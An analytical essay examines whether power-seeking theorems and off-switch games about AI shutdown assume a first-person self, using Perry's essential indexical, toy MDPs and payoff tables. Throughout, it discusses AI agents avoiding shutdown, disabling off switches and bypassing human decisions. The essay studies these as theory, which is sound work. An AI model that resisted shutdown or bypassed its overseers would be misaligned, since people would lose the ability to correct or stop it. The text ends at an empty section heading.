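# Why formal power-seeking and off-switch results contain no self, and what that shows

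## What is a first-person thought, and why does it matter to the shutdown argument?

According to the shutdown argument in AI safety, a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody had given it a wish to survive. In an early version of the argument, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) warned that unless its makers took special care, a chess-playing robot would resist any attempt to turn it off. Researchers have since built mathematical models of the situation. The machine avoids shutdown in some of these models and leaves a human free to press the off switch in others.

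The models have symbols for situations, actions and payoffs, but none that does for the agent what the word "I" does for a person. Philosophers have argued for decades about first-person thoughts, and about whether anyone could act without them. The lack of such a symbol may show that a machine can have a reason to keep itself running without any idea of itself. Or the modelers may have relied on that idea without writing it down.

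### The argument and its unstated step

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, needs only a line. If your goal is to play good chess, and you play no chess once someone turns you off, then "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off." Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. An agent has a goal that lies some way in the future.
2. If the agent shuts down, the goal will probably fail, because the agent will not be there to work for it.
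3. So the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a shorter version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

Such examples illustrate the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom (2012) put in its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will*. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else, as people file tax returns to stay out of trouble. Bostrom calls some instrumental goals convergent because reaching them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is the first such goal on his list. He adds that an artificial agent may place no value on its survival for its own sake and still care about it as a means.

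The thesis has critics. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the related claim about power but questions how useful it is for prediction. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to derive a bias towards only certain kinds of choice. Both question how often the second step holds. There is a separate gap between the second step and the third.

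Omohundro addresses the machine as "you", and the pronoun matters to the argument. Suppose an office has several delivery robots, and robot 7's goal is for coffee to reach a certain desk by noon. It has read the maintenance schedule and believes that a technician will switch off robot 7 at eleven, and that the coffee will then never arrive. If it has no idea that it is robot 7, it won't roll out of the technician's way. It has a reason to keep robot 7 running, but only the sort of reason it has to keep the coffee machine running, and it may well go looking for robot 7 to warn it. To get from reading the schedule to avoiding the technician, the robot seems to need one more premise, that the agent about to be switched off is the one doing this reasoning.

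Informal statements of the argument tend to imply that premise without stating it. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) invites the reader to imagine unplugging "from the chess robot's point of view", a phrase that already settles which robot is meant. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, comes closer to stating the premise. He traces the resistance to deactivation seen in recent AI agents to goal-directed activity combined with tools and "awareness of the situation". Bostrom's wording also leaves room for the premise, since he distinguishes having an instrumental reason from recognising one, and expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising theirs. By that distinction, Robot 7 has a reason to dodge the technician but has not recognised it.

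It is also unclear what "itself" refers to when the agent is software. Bostrom observes that an agent that can make exact duplicates of itself may care little whether one particular copy keeps running. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) finds a similar ambiguity in model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how a model should behave. These documents forbid aims that would enhance the model but do not define the self that would benefit.

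### The messy shopper

The standard example of the missing kind of premise is in Perry's (1979) *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*. Perry once followed a trail of sugar round and round a tall supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker, but he never caught up. Then he realised that he was the shopper, so he stopped walking and straightened the sack in his own cart.

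Perry stopped because he came to believe "I am making a mess", and the explanation fails if we replace the "I" with a name or description. A man who had forgotten his own name could believe "John Perry is making a mess" and keep walking. That belief explains the stop only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. A description such as "the bearded philosopher in this store" fails for the same reason. Pointing fails too. Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter, in which he sees a man with a leaking sack and says, truly, "he is making a mess". The man is Perry himself, but without realizing that, Perry would speed up to catch him instead of stopping.

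Philosophers call the belief that stopped him a de se attitude, from the Latin for "of oneself". Ninan (2019), in *De Se Attitudes and Action*, explains de se attitudes, roughly, as those one could express with "I", "me" or "my". Desires can also be de se, such as wanting to avoid harm. An impersonal attitude has no first-person element, even if it is about its holder under a name or a description. Before the realisation, Perry's impersonal beliefs about the messy shopper were all true and all about himself. Robot 7 is in the same position with its maintenance schedule.

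Perry concluded that what a person believes is different from the state they are in when they believe it, and that the state explains their action. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state and will look into their own cart, although each of them believes something about a different person. David Lewis drew a more radical conclusion in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). He used Perry's case of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, who reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building but still does not know who or where he is. Lewis also imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. If that is possible, someone can know all the facts about the world and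 still have something left to learn. Lewis proposed that to believe something is always to ascribe a property to oneself. To know where he is, Lingens needs to self-ascribe the property of being in aisle five on floor six.

*First-Person Propositions* (Caie and Ninan, 2025) describes a central, ongoing dispute over whether the objects of belief are Lewis's properties or something more traditional. The shutdown argument relies on a view Perry and Lewis share, that an agent may have any amount of impersonal information and still not know what to do, so it does not depend on how that dispute is resolved. Cappelen and Dever (2017) reject even this shared view, and hold in *Understanding 'I'* that the famous examples show nothing on their own. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, stands by his claim in the sense he originally meant.

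AI researchers have borrowed the idea. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) defines situational awareness in language models as requiring more than technical knowledge of how developers train and test such models. The knowledge must also be self-locating. In the paper's example, Brad Pitt wakes with amnesia and reads in the newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He will not look for the pills until it occurs to him that he may be this Brad Pitt. A model could likewise know how systems of its type get high scores on a safety test but not use that knowledge, because it has not recognized that it is one of them.

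### Three things that "representing oneself" can mean

People who ask whether a machine represents itself may mean any of three things, and the example of a robot vacuum cleaner is enough to distinguish them.

Suppose the cleaner stores a floor plan with marks for the sofa, the stairs and V, which is the cleaner itself. The mark for V is a self-label, meaning a symbol in the agent's map of the world that refers to the agent but that the agent treats like the symbol for any other object. Lingens had a self-label when he read the name "Rudolf Lingens" in the biography, but he still did not know that he was Lingens.

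A de se attitude would be a state that the cleaner, if it could talk, would report as "I am at the top of the stairs". Another cleaner in the same state would be representing its own position, not V's, and both would have reason to brake. The philosopher Ruth Millikan thinks that people act on "active self-names", inner names for someone whose behaviour the thinker knows how to control directly (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* sets out her view). These names are a hard case between de se attitudes and labels, because such a name always refers to the same individual, as a label does, but is tied to action in a way that no ordinary label is.

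A cheaper cleaner has no floor plan. When a sensor on its underside detects a drop, its wheels reverse, and this keeps it off the stairs. The sensor and wheels are attached to the same chassis, so the drop is always under this cleaner and the reversing always moves this cleaner. This is self-location fixed by design, which means that an agent's inputs come from one particular body and its outputs move that same body, whether or not the agent represents that fact. The cleaner avoids the stairs even though nothing in its circuit represents the cleaner, by name or in any other way, and so the circuit cannot be mistaken about which cleaner it is in.

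So a self-label can be present without any de se (first-person) attitude, and a machine with neither can still behave as if it were looking after itself. Saying that a model "has no self" therefore tells us very little unless we specify which of these it lacks.

### Shutdown in the mathematics

Most of the formal work uses a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number the agent tries to accumulate. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) give the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans. The robot's battery has two states, high and low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, if the battery is low, recharge.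 Searching finds more cans than waiting but may drain the battery, in which case a person has to rescue the robot and the reward is minus three.

This example becomes a model of shutdown if the battery is low, there is no charger, and nobody comes to rescue the robot. Ten hours remain. Waiting brings one can an hour at no risk. Searching brings three cans with probability one half; otherwise the battery dies before the robot finds anything, and the robot enters a terminal state called "off". Every action in that state leads back to it, and the reward is zero from then on. Sutton and Barto represent the end of any episode in this way.

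A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state (here the state has to include the hours left). Looking one hour ahead, searching is better, since its expected yield is one and a half cans against one. Over the whole day it is much worse:

| Policy | Expected cans in ten hours |
|---|---|
| Search every hour | just under 3 |
| Wait every hour | 10 |
| Wait for nine hours, then search | 10.5 |

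The last policy is optimal. The robot avoids the off state as long as entering it would lose cans, and takes the gamble in the final hour, when shutdown would lose none. This calculation expresses Omohundro's argument in numbers. Tarsney notes that Turner and colleagues proved their theorems about power-seeking for models of the same type.

A two-player game adds a second player whose choices matter, so what each player gets depends on both players' policies. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot moves first. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or presses the switch. Being off is worth zero. Carrying out the plan is worth some amount to the human, positive or negative, that the robot does not know for certain.

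### The puzzle

The soda-can model contains nothing equivalent to the thought "robot 7 is me". The state "low" describes a battery, but no entry records whose battery it is. "Off" is just another state, with a value of zero. Anyone can work out the best policy without asking who the robot takes itself to be, and that policy avoids shutdown for nine hours out of ten. The off-switch game's payoff table contains no first-person thought either. "The Off-Switch Game" uses "me" and "I" when it puts the robot's reasoning into English, but those words have no counterpart in its formulas.

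One can read the absence of a self from the formal results in two ways. On the "not needed" reading, the mathematics shows that the argument doesn't need the extra premise. A goal, some actions and a state in which the goal goes unserved are enough to produce instrumental self-preservation. The first-person wording of the informal argument is then a convenience, and a machine with no de se attitudes could resist being switched off for exactly the reason Omohundro gave.

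On the "assumed" reading, the mathematics does not show this, because the modeller has already specified which actions belong to the agent, which battery powers them, and that "off" is where they stop. The agent in the model never has to find any of this out. Robot 7 does, and on this reading it would need a de se attitude to do so.

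## Where is the agent in the power-seeking theorems?

The soda-can robot avoided shutdown because its reward counted cans. With a different reward, its best policy might have been to run the battery down at once. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a result that does not depend on one choice of reward, namely that in many environments, most of the goals an agent could have favour keeping it running. Some AI researchers had suspected that the worry about power-seeking machines comes from treating AI systems like people. Turner and colleagues reply that the tendency comes from symmetries in the environment. They state every definition behind that reply, so a reader can search the definitions for the agent.

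### An environment without a goal

The paper starts from a "rewardless" MDP, which has finitely many states and actions and a transition function (the probabilities of moving between states) but no rewards. It then adds a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. Keeping the two separate makes it possible to find the best policy for different reward functions in the same environment. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if two steps later.

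A state is a 1-cycle if some action taken there leads straight back to it, so the agent can stay forever. In a terminal state, like "off" in the soda-can model, the agent has to stay.

In the paper's running example, the agent can go from the start to a terminal state, a room on the left or a room on the right. Each room has two positions beyond its entrance. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either position or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one, and if it visits the other it has to step back on the next move.

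Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it like this:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects from state s onwards, and E is the average over reward functions R drawn from some distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1, where the total would grow without limit.

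In the terminal state, the agent collects the same reward r at every step, for a discounted total of r/(1 − γ). Subtracting the initial r leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, gives r. When the rewards of all states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, r averages 1/2, so the terminal state has a POWER of 1/2. From a position in the right-hand room, the agent can spend every later step in the better of two positions. By the same calculation, its POWER is the average of the larger of two independent rewards, which is 2/3. The left-hand room has a POWER between these values because the agent can use one of its positions only every other step. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

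These values depend on the distribution of rewards. Turner and colleagues point out that if all the reward sits on the terminal state, that state has the most POWER. They therefore need a way to say that such cases are the exception.

### What "most reward functions" means

Write a reward function as a list of numbers, one for each state, and shuffle the numbers among the states in every possible way. The resulting collection is the *orbit* of that reward function. A comparison such as "the right-hand room has more POWER than the terminal state" holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members agree with it as disagree. Ties don't count either way. (The full definition shuffles probability distributions over reward functions, and a single reward function is a special case.)

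Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which every member of the orbit has one ballot. "Most" means at least half of the members that take a side, so a tie is enough. It counts members without weighting them by probability. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members than others, and they add later that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

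The result about shutdown, Corollary 6.14, concerns policies that maximise average reward over an unlimited run, which is the limiting case γ = 1. In this case, only where the agent ends up matters, not the rewards it collects on the way. If the agent can reach and then stay in at least two different 1-cycles, X and Y, then for most reward functions it is optimal to end up somewhere other than X. If there is a third such 1-cycle, the opposite claim fails, so the reward functions cannot be evenly split in every orbit.

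The proof swaps the rewards of two states, X and Y. If a reward function makes X better to end in than every alternative, then after the swap Y has X's old reward and X has a lower one, so X is no longer the best. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that makes X the best is matched with a separate one that doesn't.

To apply this result to shutdown, Turner and colleagues add the premise that models of a task often represent shutdown as a terminal state. An agent that enters a terminal state stays there, so if most reward functions favour ending elsewhere, most favour never entering shutdown. This premise is about how people build models, and Tarsney cautions that results that need substantial assumptions about the environment can give only limited support to instrumental convergence in Bostrom's sense.

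The paper's illustration keeps the rules of Pac-Man but drops the score. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal "game over" state that shows the final configuration. In the example position, moving left means immediate death, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour not going left, even though most are nothing like the usual score.

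### A door with three endings

A smaller example contains the whole argument. A robot with a brush and two tins of permanent paint, one red and one blue, stands in front of a white door, and a technician is about to switch the robot off. If the robot takes the action "off", it lets the technician go ahead, and the door stays white forever. If it takes the action "on", it keeps running and must then paint the door red or blue, permanently. The rewards of the three endings are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and only the ending counts.

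"On" is optimal unless white has the highest reward. Each ending is equally likely to have the highest, so "on" is optimal with probability 2/3. Counting orderings gives the same answer:

| Highest reward | Middle | Lowest | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Red | Blue | Off |
| White | Blue | Red | Off |
| Red | White | Blue | On |
| Red | Blue | White | On |
| Blue | White | Red | On |
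| Blue | Red | White | On |

This table is the orbit of any reward function that gives the three endings different rewards (the rewards of the other states don't matter at γ = 1). Swapping white with red turns each "off" row into an "on" row, as does swapping white with blue, and no "on" row comes up twice.

The POWER of the white ending is 1/2, and the POWER of the point where the robot chooses a colour is 2/3. This second number is an expected reward that happens to equal the probability that "on" is optimal. If the rewards ran from 0 to 10, POWER would rise to 6⅔ and the probability would stay at 2/3. The two measures can also rank actions in opposite orders. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

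### Looking for the agent, symbol by symbol

The door example contains all the theory's main symbols, so we can use it to ask which of them refers to the robot.

| Symbol | What it stands for | In the door example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The set of states | The start, the choice of colour, and the three endings |
| A | The set of actions | "Off" or "on" at the start, then "red" or "blue" |
| T | Which state follows which action | "Off" leads to white, and so on |
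| γ | The weight of later rewards | 1 |
| R | A number for each state | Say, white 0.3, red 0.9, blue 0.5 |
| π | A policy, which assigns an action to each state | "On", then "red" |
| POWER | An average of optimal values from a state | 1/2 at white, 2/3 at the choice of colour |

No part of the model represents the agent. The action set comes closest, since "on" and "off" are things the robot does, but it lists only what can be done, not who does it. The model has only one set of actions, so there is no need to specify who acts. Readers add "by the robot" without noticing.

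The rewards are formally numbers attached to states of the world, though they may look like the robot's own preferences. The door being red has the number 0.9 no matter who painted it. POWER is also a property of a state. When the paper describes an agent as having more power in one state than in another, the formula compares the two states, and the agent appears only in the English sentence. The definition of power-seeking applies to actions rather than agents, so one action "seeks more POWER" than another.

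One more candidate is the state from which the calculation starts. It works a bit like the "you are here" arrow on a map, which is the sort of thing Lingens was missing in the library. However, a state in an MDP is a condition of the whole environment. Picking out one state as the current one is therefore closer to saying "now" than to saying "I", because it settles how things stand at present but not which object in the environment is the agent.

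### The same graph with other captions

If nothing in the mathematics refers to the robot, it should be possible to keep the mathematics and change what the example is about. The door allows this without even a change of endings:

| What is at stake | "Off" | "On" |
|---|---|---|
| The robot itself | The robot lets a technician switch it off | The robot keeps running and picks a colour |
| A tool | The robot drops its only brush down a lift shaft | The robot keeps the brush and picks a colour |
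| Another robot | The robot switches off the only machine that can paint | The robot leaves the machine running and tells it which colour to use |

In all three versions, "off" means the door stays white forever, and "on" means a choice between red and blue. "On" is optimal for four of the six orderings, so with probability 2/3, and POWER is 1/2 for "off" and 2/3 for "on". In the version with the brush and the version with the other machine, the robot is still running when the door stays white. So the theorem applies equally to a robot that preserves itself and to one that looks after its brush.

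Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal agents would generally "stop us from deactivating them", but the word "them" comes from the caption. If the caption referred to the brush instead, the same proof would support the conclusion that such agents generally stop people from taking their tools. That conclusion is also plausible, and it fits the paper's theme because tools are a form of power, but it isn't about self-preservation.

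Corollary 6.14 doesn't single out shutdown either. In the door example, red is the best ending in only two of the six orderings, the same as white, so the tendency not to end with a red door is as strong as the tendency not to end switched off. The paper also applies the corollary to a robot that idles in the centre of a room. For most reward functions, it is better not to idle on that spot forever. The robot can still cross the centre on its way somewhere else, but it can't pass through shutdown, because a terminal state leads to no other state. Not ending in shutdown therefore means never entering it, but only because the modeller chose to make shutdown a terminal state.

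In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) reverses the test by changing the graph while leaving the outcome about as harmless as before. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network in which every state is one step away from every other and none leads out. An agent in Dreamland does nothing except, for instance, count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem gives the opposite result, and entering is optimal for most reward functions.

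A small Dreamland is enough to change the result in the door example. Suppose that "off" leads to a choice between dreaming forever of one sheep, two sheep or three, with the door white in each case. Three of the five endings now follow "off", so "off" is optimal with probability 3/5. The robot is as useless for painting as it was when "off" meant an ordinary shutdown, but the probability has changed because "off" now leads to more endings.

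Thorstad disputes the step from such theorems to a lasting danger, but his example also shows that the count depends on the number and arrangement of the endings. His summary that agents tend to avoid 1-cycles is a little too strong, because all three of the original endings are 1-cycles and the robot must finish in one of them. The corollary supports only the claim that the robot tends not to finish in any particular one.

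### Can a state describe the agent's hardware?

A defender of the theorems could object that the states in these examples are unusually bare. A modeller can include any detail in a state, such as the robot's battery, wiring and position. Each state of the Pac-Man game shows Pac-Man in the maze, along with the ghosts. So the agent does seem to be in the model.

Pac-Man appears on the screen, but the proof of Corollary 6.14 doesn't use what the screen shows. If every screen were replaced with a serial number and the transitions stayed the same, every line of the proof would still hold, because all the proof does with states is exchange them. Besides, the yellow figure would be at best a self-label, since it appears in the state in the same way as the ghosts.

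A better version of the objection relies on the transitions instead. Shutting down the robot makes all its actions ineffective, and shutting down any other machine does not. Perhaps the transition function picks out the agent indirectly, as the thing whose breakdown makes every action ineffective. On this view, the captions were interchangeable only because the states recorded nothing but the colour of the door.

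The result changes if the states also record whether the robot ends up in the hall or the kitchen. A running robot with a brush then has four possible endings, since it can choose between two colours and two places. Without the brush the door stays white, but the robot can still choose where to stand, so it has two endings. If it is off, it stays where it is and has only one. Keeping the brush is now optimal with probability 4/6, or 2/3, while avoiding shutdown is optimal with probability 4/5, so the robot's own shutdown has become worse than the loss of a tool.

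The objection is partly right, since the numbers now differ because the actions in the model move this robot and no other. But the numbers still come from counting endings. If the robot rolls into wet cement, out of reach of the door, and gets stuck with its battery full and its processor running, it has one ending left, so avoiding the cement is also optimal with probability 4/5. A more detailed graph separates large losses of options from small ones, and the end of the robot is one large loss among others.

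The transition function depends on which body the actions move. This is an instance of self-location fixed by design. The modeller used facts about which body the actions move to specify the transitions, but no symbol in the finished model represents those facts.

### Agents that are not optimal

These results concern optimal policies, which trained systems rarely have in complicated environments. A theory of learning might still include a self, because something inside a trained system must produce its behaviour, and that could include the system's idea of itself.

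Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. They return to Pac-Man with three possible outcomes: death by a ghost, a cherry, or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and in four of them an agent that maximises utility stays alive, the same count as with the door. They then ask what property an agent's way of deciding must have for such a count to hold, and answer that it must be *retargetable*. Roughly, each setting of the agent's parameters that favours death must have n rearrangements that favour survival, and different settings must not share any of these rearrangements. It follows that at least n times as many settings favour survival as favour death. In the example, n is 2.

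This condition is easy to meet. A procedure that ignores utilities, picks one of the three outcomes at random and brings it about is retargetable, and it survives two times out of three. The condition also holds for a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 as input and chooses death only if the number is 1, but not for one that always chooses death. The theorem covers the random procedure even though that procedure has no preference between living and dying and no thoughts about itself.

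A tendency to survive also depends on whether the rearrangement applies to immediate moves or to later outcomes. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that every move except climbing down the ladder is fatal. A procedure that is retargetable over immediate moves tends to choose one of the other four, which kills the player. Most reward functions over later outcomes favour the ladder. The tendency to survive thus appears when the procedure selects among outcomes, and only if staying alive leaves more of them open.

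For trained agents, the procedure is the whole training process, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy. The result therefore depends on what training can discover. The learning algorithm DQN never got out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no rearrangement of rewards could make it train a policy that leaves. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can probably be retargeted in this way. This is an important change from the earlier theorems, which took the best policy as given. But the theorem does not establish whether a policy must represent itself to discover how to stay alive.

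Turner and Tadepalli look inside the agent only in a passage labelled as speculation. They suggest that a highly trained system may optimise "internally represented goals over its model of the environment". That model could well contain the agent, as a self-label or in some richer form, but they mention only goals, and no proof relies on the passage.

The representation of goals has a more explicit role in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023). The paper assumes that training gives the agent a goal, which it describes as internal representations of favoured and disfavoured outcomes and then simplifies to a reward function. The goal must fit the agent's behaviour in training, but many goals do. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent that has only seen the coin at the end of the level may have learned to reach the coin or to reach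 the end. The paper assumes that training picks at random among the goals that fit.

Next they put the agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down and it can't reach any state from training. Swapping the rewards of the new states therefore doesn't change anything the agent did in training. The proof swaps the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state to which the agent can keep returning. In this model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, so if shutdown was the best choice, its reward must have been the larger of the two. After the swap, the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly, so shutdown is no longer best. If there are n such states, rewards are non-negative, and the future has enough weight, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown (four-fifths when n is 4).

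So Krakovna and Kramar do give the agent something internal, but it is just a ranking of outcomes. The proof does not require the agent to have any belief about which machine the shutdown action affects, and the door example would fit their setting equally well with the brush or the robot.

Informal summaries of the theorems go further than the theorems. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) responds to the suggestion that people could simply turn off an AI that does something bad. He argues that the vast majority of objectives assign a higher score to plans that avoid shutdown, and that an AI smarter than any human "would consider and prepare for shutdown attempts". The claim about scores rests on the theorems, but the second claim describes a machine that foresees shutdown attempts and realises that it is their target, and nothing in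 the theorems corresponds to that realisation.

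## Where is the robot in the off-switch game?

The off-switch game has one symbol for the robot, R, and another for the human, H. Unlike the power-seeking theorems, it has to specify whose actions it lists, because the result of a two-player game depends on who moves when and on what each player knows. If R does for the robot what "I" does for a person, the formal work on shutdown contains a self after all.

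### Waiting for permission

In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the robot can act on its plan without asking (for instance by disabling its off switch), wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. The payoffs are as follows:

| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human allows the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

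U is the plan's value to the human. She knows it but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to get as much value as possible for the human, so the two players share the same payoff and each cell contains one number.

The robot's incentive to wait, Δ (delta), is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

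Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan of value U. If she is rational, the probability is 1 when U is zero or more and 0 when U is negative.

Suppose a household robot plans to clear out the garage. It assigns probability 0.6 to the human being glad (+10) and 0.4 to her being upset (−10). Acting without asking is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot waits for a rational human, she allows the plan when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Δ is therefore 4, the expected loss her veto prevents.

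Theorem 1 generalises this. With a rational human, Δ is the smaller of the expected loss the robot avoids by waiting instead of acting (here 4) and the expected gain it would miss by switching itself off (here 6). Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. If the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, both amounts are positive and waiting is strictly better.

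The result depends on the human's choice being informative. If she chooses at random and allows the plan half the time, waiting is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, so Δ is −1 and the robot acts without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning, which might also switch the robot off whether or not the plan was bad.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) covers the cases in between, where the human makes the better choice with some probability q. In the garage example, waiting is then worth 10q − 4, which is more than the 2 from going ahead if q is above 0.6. Because the possible gain and loss are equal in size, the robot waits exactly when the human is more likely to choose correctly than the robot would be by going ahead.

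### The same game with a shipment

Being switched off enters these calculations only as a payoff of 0. The same calculations therefore apply to a purchasing program that can send a shipment at once, ask the manager first, or cancel it. A good shipment is worth +10 and a bad one −10, with the same probabilities as before, and a cancelled shipment is worth 0. Asking a rational manager is worth 6, sending without asking is worth 2, and Theorem 1 holds with the same proof, even though the program keeps running whatever the manager decides.

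Shutdown could be worse than a cancelled shipment, because a robot that is off can't do next week's jobs. Suppose its payoff is −3 instead of 0. The human still presses the switch when the plan is worth −10, so waiting is now worth 6 − 1.2 = 4.8, and Δ falls to 2.8. A cancellation fee of 3 has exactly the same effect on the shipment game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the payoff for "off" to zero "without loss of generality". They can do this in a game about a single plan because only the difference between that payoff and the plan's value matters.

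The literature contains versions of the game in which nobody switches anything off. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, that considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's estimate of the hotel's value to her is spread evenly between −40 and 60. Booking at once has an expected value of 10, and asking first has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18. If Alice says no, Rob just doesn't book. Wängberg and colleagues stress that the game models any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also state their main lesson in terms of deferring to another actor.

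The theorem is therefore about when to defer to a better-informed party. The model contains no wish to survive, so the theorem doesn't show uncertainty overcoming one. When the human chooses at random, the robot bypasses her because acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 1. The purchasing program would bypass a manager who chose at random for the same reason.

### "Me" and R

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain Theorem 1 in English by having the robot reason that if H doesn't "switch me off", the plan must be good for H. If H does, the plan must be bad, "so it's good that I won't be allowed to do it."

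Perry's supermarket case suggests testing these pronouns by replacing them with a name. If H allows the plan, the plan is good for H, and R carries it out. If H presses the switch, the plan is bad for H, and R doesn't carry it out. So waiting is R's best move, and the derivation of Δ has lost nothing. In the supermarket, the name left a gap between what Perry believed and what he did. A similar gap could arise here only after the derivation, between the conclusion that waiting is R's best move and an actual robot's waiting. Game theory has no such gap, because whoever solves the game assigns R's best move to R.

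A player label usually marks which moves belong to a player, what that player knows, and which payoffs are theirs. In the off-switch game, the robot and the human share payoffs, so the label R marks only the robot's moves and knowledge. Nothing in the power-seeking theorems marks this much about the agent, but R is still a way of sorting entries in the game's definition, as is the human's label.

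Unlike the word "I", which refers to whoever uses it, R refers to the robot no matter who uses it. If the human writes "R should wait" in her notes, she means the same thing the robot would mean by it. If the robot stored the whole game in memory, R would be its label for itself, but the human could store an identical copy and every entry would still refer to the same thing as in the robot's copy.

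Knowing everything about a game doesn't settle which player one is. Two people can know all the rules of chess, including that White moves first, and still need to find out who has the white pieces. Like Lewis's two gods, a robot and a human could each know the entire off-switch game without knowing which player they were. The robot might work it out by reasoning, "H knows the value of the plan and I don't, so I'm not H." But that inference relies on "I" and isn't part of the game.

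### What the robot doesn't know

Later versions of the game change what the players know. Wängberg and colleagues represent the robot's uncertainty by adding a third player, Nature, who moves first and at random. Nature chooses the plan's value and whether the human will choose rationally, and the robot observes neither choice. The robot is not uncertain about which player it is, because Nature doesn't choose that. Its best move depends on five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, the plan's average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human chooses rationally in each of those cases.

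In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the robot can know things that the human doesn't. In one example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

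| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best reply is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So the assistant won't necessarily always defer, even to a perfectly rational human.

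Garber and colleagues describe this as avoiding shutdown, but "off" in the example means only that the code doesn't run. The assistant's private knowledge is also about the code. If the assistant instead knew that one of its own components was faulty, the fault would be just another fact about the state in the model, like the version of the operating system.

Neth's criticism comes closer to self-knowledge. Theorem 1 resembles a result by the statistician I. J. Good, that an agent maximising expected utility never expects to do worse by receiving free information. Good's result requires the agent to be certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth argues that an advanced AI system would probably realise it is a physical system whose updating could go wrong. It might then have reason to refuse the information, and so might not defer.

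This robot has to predict how well it will reason later. The model requires only a probability that R will update wrongly, although the natural way to phrase the prediction is "I might misunderstand her answer." The modeller uses one label for both the player who makes the prediction and the player it is about, so the robot doesn't have to discover that they are the same.

### What counts as switching the agent off?

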